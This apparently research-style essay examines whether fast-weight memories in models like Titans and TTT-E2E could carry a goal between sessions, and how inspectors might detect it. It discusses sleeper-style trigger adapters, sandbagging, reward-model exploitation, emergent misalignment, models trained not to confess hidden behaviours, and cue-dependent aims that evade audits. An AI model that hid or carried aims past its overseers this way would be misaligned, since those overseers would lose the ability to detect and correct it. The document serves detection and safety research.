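The second term does not depend on writes made during X1, so training does not favour writes in X1 for helping with X2. If the memory carried over, the second term would be L(X2; W(X1)), where W(X1) is the fast weights after X1, and a write that helped with X2 would lower the loss.

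The main models described so far have their memory reset during training. Titans trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens and TTT-E2E on sequences of up to 128,000. Tandon and colleagues removed documents shorter than 8,000 tokens from pre-training to avoid resetting the MLPs between documents in one sequence.

Training therefore doesn't teach the model to carry a goal into another episode, but the model could still do so. If an operator stops resetting the memory, the model processes the next session as more of the same text. A model that has learned to return to a task 100,000 tokens later might then return to one from an earlier session, such as an unfinished migration. Training with resets has also never penalised the model for acting on a goal from an earlier session.

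An agent's memory can work over somewhat longer waits than those it trained on. The best of Waide and Lieck's agents that trained on waits of 96 to 100 steps scored perfectly on waits of up to 175 steps, but did worse at 200 steps. Agents trained on shorter waits could handle fewer extra steps. Some agents also failed at waits shorter than those in their training, possibly because momentum had not yet built up the stored signal.

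Waide and Lieck's training method also shows that the pressure to carry information doesn't depend entirely on gradients reaching back to the original write. Their agents learned the task even though the outer loop sent no gradient from one chunk to an earlier one, so it couldn't directly favour a write for being useful to a later chunk. They suggest that early inputs left chance patterns in the memory, which later processing learned to use. Some pressure to carry goals could therefore remain if a developer kept the fast weights between training sessions but stopped the gradient at each boundary.

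Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for what its actions achieve. It could deliberately add pressure to carry a goal forward if a single task covered several sessions. Suppose the agent is rewarded when it completes the migration on the fourth day, and its fast weights persist until then. Fast-weight updates that preserve the goal would raise the reward, and so would slow weights that make the agent act on it. Training could also produce a general tendency to resume unfinished work, which would be stored in the slow weights and remain after the fast weights were reset. Whether the agent then dropped a cancelled task would depend partly on whether its training included cancellations.

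A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that current long-context data can't teach this kind of learning because books, PDFs and joined snippets don't show an agent failing, receiving feedback and improving. The commenter expects reinforcement learning to produce the ability if a model needs it to earn high rewards, but notes that the method is expensive and that few open-ended tasks have rewards a model can't exploit.

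*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post from June 2026, presents arguments but no experiments on how learning after deployment could change a model's goals. It suggests that tasks lasting weeks could increase the pressure to plan around consequences. It also cites Alex Mallen's argument that, even without an outer loop, a model with an aim that involves influencing later copies of itself has a reason to pass that aim on, so such aims may spread wherever memory persists. In the designs here, the update rule writes to the memory automatically, so the model could influence what it stores mainly through the text it generates and the inputs its actions bring in.

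### The inner loss and a learned goal

A TTT layer contains an optimiser with an explicit objective, which is to minimise the loss ‖f(k; W) − v‖². This loss measures only how accurately the memory returns a vector. A memory can store either "finish the migration" or "cancel the migration" with zero loss, so the objective is not a goal in the sense of the migration example. The formula is also the same in every episode, so it can't be the goal that one episode passes to the next.

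*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) discusses a different possibility, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. Such a model, called a mesa-optimiser, searches for outputs or plans that score well on its own objective. That objective emerges from training and can differ from the one the developers used.

The distinction is less clear in a TTT layer because the outer loop learns the keys and values, which partly determine what the memory is trained to fit. But the inner loop searches for memory weights, not for actions. Evidence for a learned goal would have to come from how the model chooses actions, and a low inner loss wouldn't be evidence either way.

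### Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning

The closest evidence that weights can carry a disposition comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues (2025) described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misaligned on unrelated questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the original work, a model trained only on insecure code could endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny.

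In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and tested the model on eight harmless questions with 50 responses to each. Training on the risky answers caused misalignment even when the only trainable part was a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Such an adapter adds one outer product to a weight matrix. A single write to a linear memory has the same simple form, so that form doesn't rule out a broad effect on behaviour. However, the adapter was trained over many steps on one kind of answer, whereas a memory write is a single step.

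The effect was also fragile. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from further misalignment, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

To study where misalignment spreads, Askin and colleagues created 4,100 training prompts for each combination of three subjects and four tasks, such as advice and summarisation. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) likewise reports that similarity to the training data, measured in the model's internal representations, strongly predicts the effect. If fast weights followed the same pattern, a disposition from Monday's migration would be more likely to appear in similar long jobs than in the answer to a casual question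 about databases.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misalignment appeared in substantially fewer steps under supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, than under reinforcement learning. Further training on secure code realigned the model.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a trait passes between models through data that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) prompted a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it generate 10,000 number sequences. They removed any output that contained other text, trained a "student" copy on the numbers without that prompt, and asked the student about its favourite animal. An unmodified model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of responses. The table shows the percentages after training with a rank-32 adapter under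 different system prompts (the opening instructions that tell the model who it is).

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested without prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The effect was strong only when training and testing used the same named prompt. A disposition can therefore depend on a cue, as stored content does. The effect also disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA. Askin and colleagues, who also used LoRA, found that a student model could pick up misalignment even from text it had written itself, when the teacher only scored its tokens.

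TTT-E2E's updates on its own output resemble subliminal learning in some respects. However, Nief and colleagues' student trained without the prompt that had shaped the teacher's data, whereas TTT-E2E updates its weights using the same context in which it generated the text, so the average effect of freely sampled text is zero.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that updating ordinary weights during inference can also weaken a model's safety training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the general reason that later learning changes the same weights that hold a model's safety training. A separate memory leaves those weights unchanged, although its output can still affect what they do.

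*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that examples with large gradients damage safety the most in ordinary fine-tuning. Titans makes its strongest writes when gradients are large, but those gradients come from an associative loss and change a separate memory, so they may not cause the same damage.

### A test that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether fast weights carry a goal from one episode to another. A test could adapt the migration example:

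1. Train two versions of an agent with the same fast-weight memory. Reset one version after every session, and let the other keep its memory across several sessions of a task.
2. Run many matched pairs of first sessions with each version. In one session of each pair, the user wants all data moved to the new server. In the other, the user wants all data kept on the old one.
3. Save the full state of the memory, including any momentum, and delete the KV cache and all notes.
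4. Load the saved state into a new session with an unrelated task that requires the agent to create a table. Don't mention the earlier aim, and record which server the agent chooses.

A consistent difference within the pairs would show that the memory carried something that affected the choice. Starting from W0 would give a baseline, and putting the instruction in a note would show how strongly the agent acts on it as text. In another control, the first session would mention the same aim only in a document about a different company. If this shifted the choice just as much, the memory might be carrying an association with one server rather than the user's aim.

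Further sessions could help distinguish content from disposition. Content would be the more likely explanation if the effect appeared mainly after a mention of the migration and the agent could state the instruction. If the effect appeared across many tasks without a cue and the agent could not state the instruction, disposition would be more likely. The test should also include cancelling the aim in the second session and checking the agent's choices in a third. If the agent trained with resets carried the aim as reliably as the other agent, the span of training would matter less than the argument from the loss suggests.

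## Do these memories count as notes or as weights?

Designers of fast-weight memories describe them in conflicting ways. Sun and colleagues call the inner model's matrix W "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", while Behrouz and colleagues write that the Titans memory learns to store data "into its parameters".

Both are right, but about different properties. Sun and colleagues are describing where W's values come from, since the layer computes them afresh from every sequence. Their sample code registers the three projections as trainable parameters and leaves W out, so a normal saved copy of the network wouldn't include it. The starting value W0 is an exception because the outer loop trains it, so Sun and colleagues also call it θ_init and list it with the other trained parameters. W therefore starts as a trained parameter and becomes a hidden state once the layer processes the first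 token.

Behrouz and colleagues are describing how the model uses the numbers. Their example of a model that encodes the past in its parameters is a language model that has memorised its training data. In the earlier two-token example, the matrix [[3, 0], [1, 0]] came entirely from token A, so it is a record of the input. The layer then used the matrix as a parameter by multiplying the next query by it.

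### Six tests

The word "parameter" therefore doesn't settle whether a memory behaves like notes or like weights. Six narrower questions are more useful:

1. Readability: can a person read the stored content as text?
2. Entry: does the content arrive as separate items that attention can weigh against other input, or does it change how the model processes that input?
3. Lifetime: how long does the content stay in place?
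4. Writing: who or what controls what goes into the memory?
5. Removal: can someone delete one item and leave the rest as it was?
6. Sharing: how many users or copies of the model draw on the same content?

A notes file and an ordinary fine-tuned model are opposites in readability, entry and removal, and usually in sharing. They are alike in lifetime, since both last until someone replaces them. The table describes each memory as its developers normally use it.

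| Memory | Readable? | How content enters | Lifetime | What controls writing | Can someone remove one item? | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Yes | As input | Until someone deletes it | A person, a program or the model | Yes | Usually one user or project |
| KV cache | No | As input | Usually one session | Automatic, every token | Partly | One session |
| TTT-Linear | No | Changes a layer's function | One sequence | Automatic, every token | No | One sequence |
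| Titans as context | No | Both ways | One sequence | Automatic, every segment | No | One sequence |
| Titans as layer | No | Changes what attention receives | One sequence | Automatic, every token | No | One sequence |
| TTT-E2E | No | Changes general-purpose MLPs | One sequence | Automatic, every 1,000 tokens | No | One sequence |
| Saved session adapter | No | Changes general-purpose weights | Until someone deletes it | An update after each session | Only the whole adapter | One user |
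| Memory layer with sparse writes | No | Changes rows that a layer looks up | Until another write or a restoration | A training run that selects rows | Sometimes | Every user of the model |

### Removing one item

A KV cache keeps its entries separate, so software can delete one. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes several compression methods that routinely do this. One of them, H2O, keeps only the most recent tokens and those that receive the most attention. The table lists "partly" because later tokens may have drawn on an entry before it was deleted, and their own entries in higher layers may still contain some of its content.

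In TTT-Linear, even subtracting a token's write exactly doesn't remove all of the token's influence. After tokens A and B, the matrix was [[1.92, −1.44], [1.84, 1.12]]. Subtracting A's write leaves [[−1.08, −1.44], [0.84, 1.12]], which returns (−1.8, 1.4) for B's key instead of B's value, (0, 2). B's write was a correction to what the matrix already contained, so it still depends on A. To remove both A's write and its effect on B's, an operator would have to reset the memory and replay the text without A, but that text would still include anything the model had generated in response to A.

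### Titans as context

This version of Titans is the hardest to classify. Attention can ignore the vectors retrieved from memory, as it might ignore an irrelevant note, and Behrouz and colleagues count this as an advantage of the design. But the layer then queries the updated memory with attention's output y and computes its final output as

o = y ⊗ M(y)

where ⊗ is a gate. Suppose, as a simplification, that the gate multiplies each entry of y by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the memory's answer. If y is (2, −1) and the gate is (0.9, 0.1), the output is (1.8, −0.1). A memory with a different history might produce the gate (0.1, 0.9), and the output would then be (0.2, −0.9). Attention could have ignored every retrieved vector in both cases, and the earlier text would still have changed the result.

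A residual connection carries the block's input around the gate, which limits the gate's influence, and training could produce a gate that barely responds to the memory. The ablations in *Titans* don't compare the memory's effect through the gate with its effect through attention to the retrieved vectors. An experiment could compare them by blocking that attention in one run and, in another, holding the gate at the values it would have with W0.

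In the memory-as-layer version of Titans, attention receives only the memory's output for each token. It can weigh one token against another, but it can't give less weight to past content separately, because that content is already mixed into each token. TTT-Linear also mixes past content into every token's output. Its layer normalisation rescales what the matrix returns to a standard size, so even a query that matches nothing in the memory well can receive a full-sized addition.

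### Adapters and memory layers

A saved adapter is a set of weights, but one recent design gives it some advantages of notes. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, describe a system that processes each session with a trained encoder, which produces a fixed-size set of vectors, q. A gate merges these with the memory of earlier sessions, h:

h_new = z ⊙ h_old + (1 − z) ⊙ q

Each entry of z lies between 0 and 1 and depends on both h_old and q. A decoder then converts h into a LoRA adapter for a frozen language model. An operator who switches to another language model has to retrain only the decoder and can keep the accumulated memory. Text notes can also move between models, but an ordinary adapter normally works only with the model it was trained with.

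Merging makes it hard to remove a single session. If z were 0.9 throughout, the first session would still make up 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, of h after ten sessions. An operator who had kept every session's q could rebuild h from the other sessions, though later ones might repeat what the removed session contained.

In a memory layer with sparse writes, the stored rows are ordinary parameters. But the layer that Lin and colleagues used multiplies what it retrieves by a gate computed from the current token, so the current input can reduce the effect of stored content. In the memory-as-context version of Titans, the memory instead gates the result of processing the current input.

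### The case for notes

Fast weights are separate from the slow weights, so deleting them restores the original model exactly, as deleting a notes file does. They normally belong to one sequence or user, so one user's memory can't overwrite another's. Tandon and colleagues treat this as central to test-time training, which they compare to a brain that learns within one person's life. They contrast it with a chatbot that developers fine-tune every hour on the latest news, which changes over time but is the same for every user at any given moment.

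Fast weights that are reset after each episode cannot serve the main purpose of notes, which is to keep information for a later episode. They are closer to the context a model is currently reading. A note also becomes part of that context when the model reads it and converts its text into a KV cache.

Saving and reloading the state lets the memory persist, but other problems remain. *MAPLE* gives the example of a note that a user "prefers code examples over prose explanations". The user can read, correct or delete the note, and a developer can check whether it was in the model's context when the model gave a strange answer. They can't do this with a file of fast weights, at least without special tools. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) describes memories in hidden states and weights as generally harder to inspect, edit, trace to particular observations or move to an incompatible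 model.

### The case for weights

The argument for counting these memories as weights is that nobody can read fast weights, gradient descent writes them, and they affect the model's output without the model reading them as text. *NextMem* (2026) defines parametric memory as a model's base parameters plus accumulated changes, θ⁰ + Δθ. ParaTTT's formula, W0 + ΔW, has the same form. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, lists Titans as parametric memory because it stores information in the parameters of a dedicated module.

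The first two points are weak because they don't separate weights from other kinds of memory. A KV cache is also unreadable. Gradient descent can produce exactly the running sum of linear attention, which few people would call a weight update. Conversely, the method in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* changes ordinary MLP weights with a closed-form formula, without gradient steps during use, and RPMem produces an adapter in a forward pass.

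The third point is much stronger. It fits TTT-E2E best, because the updated MLPs help process every token. It applies only partly to the memory-as-context version of Titans, where some stored content enters as input.

If the operator resets the state, even TTT-E2E's changes can't affect a later episode or another user, and such effects are much of what makes a weight update important. If the operator saves the state, the case for counting the changes as weights is far stronger. A reloaded TTT-E2E state is in effect a large adapter for one user, and *MAPLE* (2026) and the survey by Hu and colleagues both classify adapters as parametric memory.

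### The case for a third category

Hu and colleagues propose a third category, latent memory, which "sits between explicit data and fixed model weights". They place Titans there because the rest of the model works with the vectors the memory returns, even though an MLP's weights produce those vectors. This is a reasonable view of what the model uses, but it fits poorly with their own definition of latent memory, which excludes content in "dedicated parameter sets". Their table of methods also lists the form of the Titans memory as neural weights.

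Other surveys draw the boundary elsewhere. *Toward Efficient Agents* classes Titans and two other systems, MemoryLLM and M+, as parametric, while Hu and colleagues class all three as latent. The disagreement comes from relying on different tests:

- *Toward Efficient Agents* calls a memory latent if it stays in the model's activations and changes no parameters.
- *NextMem* describes latent memory as vectors that enter through the model's input embeddings, so its definition depends on entry.
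- *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) adds a claim about lifetime: "Unlike weight-based memory, state memory is not durable." *MAPLE* says that latent memory is typically lost when a session ends.

A category based on how long the state lasts fails once an operator saves that state. A better definition is a state that the model computes from its input and then uses as a function. This covers TTT-Linear, Titans and TTT-E2E, whether the state is reset or reloaded. It is probably the most accurate of the three labels, but it groups a small matrix inside one layer with the MLPs of a quarter of the network. The label is therefore little help in judging how widely the stored content can affect behaviour.

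### Which differences matter for a carried goal

How long a memory lasts matters most, because a goal has to survive to reach a later episode. How the memory enters the model's processing affects what form the goal can take. A goal stored as a separate item is content that a later instruction can contradict, whereas a change to how the model processes everything is more likely to act as a disposition. Hu and colleagues recommend parametric memory for consistent personas and "deeply ingrained behavioral or stylistic patterns", and text for information that needs exact corrections. Their advice fits this distinction, but it is based on the general properties of each type of memory, not on an experiment with goals.

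RPMem offers some evidence that a saved adapter can affect choices across sessions. On PERMA, which tests how a system forms, revises and uses memories of a user over successive sessions, Qwen3-8B scored 85.5 per cent with RPMem and 72.5 per cent with the full history in its prompt. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model remembers a stated preference, RPMem scored 69.8 per cent after 10 intervening turns, while the strongest text-based memory scored 81.3. After 300 turns, RPMem was slightly ahead, at 74.8 to 73.5. Zhao and colleagues trained the gate on each benchmark's own training data, which helps it keep the kind of information that benchmark tests. Remembering a preference is also very different from resuming an unfinished task that nobody has mentioned.

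Control over what enters memory matters because an automatic update rule stores a goal from a web page or a command's output in the same way as one from the user. With a notes file, a person or program can choose what to keep. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the model could train on its own filtered or rephrased version of the text, or on a review of earlier batches, instead of on the raw text. They expect this to protect the memory from unhelpful input, as gates do in recurrent networks. It would also let the model choose the words that shape its later weights, much as an agent chooses what to write in its notes.

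How widely a memory is shared determines how many later episodes a stored goal could reach. How easy the memory is to read or delete has little bearing on whether the goal carries over, but it does affect whether anyone notices the goal and can remove it. A plain note such as "finish the migration" is easy to read and delete, yet it may carry that goal more reliably than any fast-weight memory. Whether a gradient step or a formula wrote the memory makes no difference in itself, and neither does whether its developers call it a state or a parameter.

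### What deployment changes

An operator can change some answers in the table without changing the architecture. Suppose a TTT-E2E model finishes a long session with one user. If the operator resets the fast weights, they have served as working memory for that session. If the operator saves them and loads them when that user returns, they work as a personal adapter. If the operator loads them for everyone, they amount to an update of the model, like the hourly fine-tuning of the chatbot. The three cases differ only in how long the weights last and how many people they affect. In each case, the weights are unreadable and enter the computation in the same way.

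The same is true of the other memories. An operator can keep a KV cache after a session, or give each user separate rows in a memory layer, as *User as Engram* does. A company can load one notes file into every employee's sessions, which gives the file a reach closer to that of a model update.

Developers may have good reasons to stop resetting these memories. Tandon and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot kept adapting its control policy to a video stream of its workstation and improved much more without resets. They argue that experience in the world is usually connected, so what a system learns from one problem often helps with the next.

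## Can the contents of such a memory be inspected?

Anyone with a saved copy of the fast weights can read every number in the memory. It is difficult to work out what the numbers mean, where they came from and how they will affect the model.

### What a snapshot leaves open

The earlier two-token example started from W0 = 0 and, after the writes for tokens A and B, ended with the matrix

W = [[1.92, −1.44], [1.84, 1.12]]

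We can start again from zero and write two different tokens with the same rule, W ← W + (v − Wk)kᵀ. Token C has the key (1, 0) and the value (1.92, 1.84), so the first write gives [[1.92, 0], [1.84, 0]]. Token D has the key (0, 1) and the value (−1.44, 1.12). D's key is at a right angle to C's, so the memory returns (0, 0) for it. The second write therefore adds D's whole value as the second column, which gives exactly the same matrix as before.

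Nobody could tell from this matrix whether the layer had read A and B or C and D. Infinitely many other pairs would also produce it, since any two perpendicular keys of length 1 work if their values are W's outputs for those keys. But the layer must have made at least two writes, because each write adds one outer product and no single outer product equals this matrix. In a real model, the slow weights also limit which keys and values a text can produce, but different texts could still lead to the same state or to states too similar to tell apart.

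Two copies of a model with the same slow weights, fast weights, momentum and context will give the same probabilities for the next token, however they reached that state. But their history matters for deciding who is responsible for a stored instruction. If an agent keeps moving tables to a new server, a snapshot of its state can't establish whether the instruction came from a user or from a web page.

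### Logging and replaying the inputs

An operator who logs everything the model reads and generates can rebuild the memory's state at any moment by replaying the log from the initial weights, W0. The operator can also replay the log without one passage to estimate that passage's effect.

An exact replay requires more than the text:

- The slow weights, W0 and the settings of the update rule must be the same.
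- The model must read its own earlier output from the log instead of generating it again.
- The boundaries between mini-batches or chunks must be the same. If A and B share a mini-batch, the matrix is [[3, 0], [2.2, 1.6]] instead of the one above.
- The number of passes over the text must be the same, and updates must be on or off at the same points. In their retrieval tests, Zhao and Jones updated the memory once after each full reading and turned updates off while the model answered. In another demonstration, they updated it every 32 tokens.
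- The chip must do the arithmetic in the same order.

The last condition matters because computers round their results. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, because each sum is rounded back down, while adding 2 once gives 258. Software may group additions differently on another chip, or when it handles more requests at once, so a replay could produce slightly different weights.

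In a linear memory, such differences don't necessarily grow. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, derives how a difference δ between two Gated DeltaNet states changes when both receive the same later keys and values:

δ ← γ δ(I − βkkᵀ)

Here γ is the share of the old memory that the forgetting gate keeps, and β is the strength of the write. The new values cancel because both states receive them. If γ and β lie between 0 and 1 and the keys have length 1, the difference between the states can only shrink or stay the same. This guarantee doesn't extend to a full network, because a slightly different output from one layer changes the keys and values in later layers. A deep memory lacks it even within a single layer. An operator who stores a checksum of the original state can still check whether a replay was exact.

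Reading the log isn't enough to predict its effect on the weights. In the subliminal learning experiments, a person who checked every number sequence would have found nothing wrong. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores how much each input token contributed to one of the model's outputs. It works backwards from that output through the reads, corrections and gates of a Gated DeltaNet memory. The method needs the complete sequence, so it works with a log but not with a snapshot alone.

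### Querying the memory with chosen keys

A linear memory is easy to query exhaustively. The queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) return the two columns of the matrix, and every other answer is a combination of those. A head of width 64 takes 64 queries. This only recovers numbers already in the snapshot, so meaningful queries are more useful. An operator could run "Which server should hold the new table?" through the model and record what each layer's memory returns. Those answers are vectors, so someone still has to translate them into words or measure how they change the model's predictions.

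When the memory is a neural network, the answers to a few queries don't determine the rest as simply, but they can still be informative. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) describes a method that characterises a small network by its responses to a limited set of chosen inputs. The method also records the responses of the hidden layers, and it typically outperformed an earlier method that used only the final output. One of its tasks was to predict an image classifier's accuracy, which is much easier than listing what a memory contains.

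Failing to retrieve a fact from the memory is weak evidence that the fact isn't stored there. In the small Titans test by Zahn and Chana, the memory fitted all its facts, but accuracy depended heavily on whether the question was open or multiple-choice. Someone who asked only open questions would have underestimated what the weights contained.

Reads from memory are easiest to interpret when the memory is a table of rows and the software logs what it writes to each row. Zhao and Jones traced the rows their model read during a needle-in-a-haystack test, where the text contained five codes, each with a six-digit number, and the model had to produce the number for one of them. For each digit, the model read eight rows in each of two layers. Most of these rows had last been written from the right place in the text and held the correct next digit. Others came from a different code or from unrelated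 sentences, but the model combined all 16 rows and still produced the right number.

The same model has gates that control how much each token draws on the memory. When it read an encyclopedia article about Sakana AI, the upper memory layer's gate opened mainly at rare names, while the lower layer's gate stayed open for almost every token. In versions with full attention, the gates stayed close to zero. An inspector could therefore use the gates to see when stored content can affect the output, even without knowing what that content is.

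### Comparing the model with a reset copy

A more direct approach is to measure the memory's effect on the model's behaviour without reading its contents. The operator gives the same prompts to two copies of the model, one with the saved fast weights and one with those weights reset to W0. Any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the memory. Comparing the probabilities of possible answers is more sensitive than comparing the answers themselves.

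The comparison covers only the prompts that someone thinks to try. If a stored aim affects 1 per cent of tasks, the chance that 300 randomly chosen tasks include at least one affected task is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. With 50 tasks, the chance is about 39 per cent. If the aim depends on a rare cue, random tasks may never reveal it.

Questioning a model can miss behavior that appears only after a cue. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained adapters that made a model refer to a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a certain code. Another language model then tried to guess the topic from the tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. Its guesses for Qwen3-4B scored an average of 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the code to the questions made the topics much easier to identify,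 but an inspector wouldn't normally know the code.

Asking the model about its aim is another behavioural test. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing inspection methods, found that newly trained models often admitted those behaviours when asked. The models needed further training to stop them from confessing. By contrast, Goel and colleagues' models scored only 1.21 when asked directly what topic they had been trained on. A model might find it easier to report an aim stored as content than a disposition, but neither experiment tested this in fast weights.

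### Reading the internal state

Some tools read the numbers inside a model directly. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Most work with these tools has been on transformers.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three such tools on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV, and most of them worked. In one experiment, they trained versions of Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts with "Alice" could still recover the correct answers for prompts with "Bob". However, the probes read the residual stream, the vector that each layer passes to the next, rather than the recurrent state that stores the earlier text.

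Another of their experiments did involve the state. They ran RWKV on an instruction to use French and on one to write in English, then subtracted the English state from the French one. When they added half of this difference to the model's state after the prompt "Tell me a story about dogs", the model wrote the story in French. The prompt contained no instruction about language, so the change to the state was enough to make the model use French. This shows that an instruction can act through a recurrent state, although the researchers made the change themselves and the effect occurred within a single episode.

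Young's more recent work, WriteSAE, examines individual writes to such a state using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each state as a combination of a few of them. Each pattern is an outer product, the same form as a write in Gated DeltaNet. To test whether a pattern captures what a write does, Young replaces the real write with the pattern and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change.

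At 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, inserting the pattern disturbed the predictions less than deleting the write did. Compared with inserting the pattern, the typical disturbance was 2.7 times as large after deletion and 4.9 times as large with a random pattern. In Mamba-2, the pattern did better than deletion at 88.1 per cent of positions. This is a modest standard, because an imperfect substitute can meet it.

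Some of the patterns have a recognisable role. One appears next to the numerals in lists, another at names that the text has just introduced, and a third in the continuation of factual statements. For Gated DeltaNet, Young also gives a formula for how much an added pattern raises the score of a particular word:

change in score ≈ G · (w · q) · (v · u)

G is the share of the write that the forgetting gates have kept, w is the address part of the pattern, q is a later query, v is the content part, and u is the vector the model uses to score the word. The change is large when the gates have kept much of the write, q matches w, and v points in a similar direction to u. Across eight patterns, the formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the median case. It can therefore be used to estimate which words an item stored in a linear memory will make more likely.

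The method did no better than chance on the one head that Young tested in the larger Qwen3.5-4B. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start produced similar numbers of patterns, but less than 1 per cent of them matched between runs, so they don't form a fixed vocabulary for reading memories. The patterns also describe common features of text, such as lists and names, which are much less specific than "finish the migration".

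No published study appears to have applied such tools to the fast weights of Titans, TTT-MLP or TTT-E2E. Researchers could start with a probe for aims, saving the fast weights after matched sessions like those in the proposed test for a carried goal and training a classifier to tell the two aims apart. The classifier would have to work on wordings it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it might only have learned to recognise a phrase. Even then, it would show only that the aim can be read from the weights. Researchers would still need to compare the model with a reset copy to find out whether it acts on the aim.

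### Comparing a snapshot with W0

All sequences start from the same W0, so an operator can subtract W0 from a snapshot to see what changed. In ParaTTT, the difference is the stored ΔW. In Titans, the forgetting gate also shrinks W0, and the difference includes that shrinkage. Once the gate has halved W0, the difference contains roughly −W0/2 regardless of the text. Comparing the snapshot with one from a neutral text of the same length would remove some of this effect.

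The evidence on reading such differences comes from fine-tuned models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the original and fine-tuned models' activations instead of their weights. They ran both models on the first five tokens of thousands of texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the differences in a middle layer. They translated the average into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the effect. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments".

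An AI agent then had to work out from these results what each of 33 models had been trained on. For comparison, another agent had to do this using only conversations with both models.

| Agent | Identified the broad subject (%) | Gave a largely correct description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, 5 questions | 91 | 30 |
| With activation differences, no questions | 82 | 24 |
| Conversation only, 50 questions | 39 | 1 |

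One of the models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. The agent given the activation differences identified this without asking any questions. A trait can therefore be detected from its effect on the model even when it can't be seen in the training text.

The traces are strong partly because the training data is so uniform. When everything a model trains on shares a subject, the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. The traces shrank when Minder and colleagues mixed in unrelated text, and when that text made up half the data, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none.

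A day spent only on database migration would be uniform in this sense, and its effect on TTT-E2E's weights might be easy to detect. A single instruction in a day of mixed work would probably be much harder to find. The technique needs no special training and could be used on any fast-weight model by running the model once with the snapshot and once with W0.

The "weight lens" in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) is a related method that examines the weights without running the changed model. It takes a list of candidate words and measures how strongly a LoRA update points in the direction of each one. It identified the hidden trait of nearly every model tested, including traits that didn't appear in the images the models generated. The lens uses matrices whose output goes directly into the residual stream. In-Place TTT updates matrices of this kind (W_down), so the method might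 transfer fairly easily. But someone has to supply the candidate words, and an aim such as "keep the old server running until nobody is watching" may not correspond to any one word.

### Models that describe weight changes

A newer approach is to train a model to explain the changes in words. Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 small adapters, each with a different hidden topic, and used 4,660 of them to train one more adapter. Adding this last adapter to a changed model makes the model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?". On the 100 remaining topics, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5.

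The adapter could name a topic but not the code that activated it. When Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the three-digit codes, it got none of the 100 right for any of the five models they tested. The original version had learned to describe one kind of change and barely helped with others, scoring only 1.25 on adapters trained on news stories instead of hidden topics.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on a much wider range of behaviours, using a model with 70 billion parameters. On AuditBench, an investigating agent with their adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. They also tested the adapter on a model that had been trained to exploit the errors of a reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and had learned 52 separate habits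 for doing so. Over 100 questions, its answers described 16 of these habits but never the aim behind them, which is the most important part for a carried goal.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Shenoy and colleagues asked models about sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Two models that did this reported it in 33.0 per cent of responses, but a group of models that didn't falsely reported it in 15.8 per cent. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that introspection adapters missed some behaviours entirely and consistently reported others that weren't there. Their method, which uses the model's training data as well as the model itself, detected all seven behaviours they tested and roughly halved the rate of false reports. For a fast-weight memory, the session log would have to replace the training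 data, which is another reason to keep the log.

Results are much weaker when the updates vary. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a model to describe previously unseen updates to its own weights. At least one of 100 descriptions was correct for 2 per cent of updates that added knowledge and 16 per cent of those that changed behaviour. An inspector would also have to work out which of the 100 descriptions to believe.

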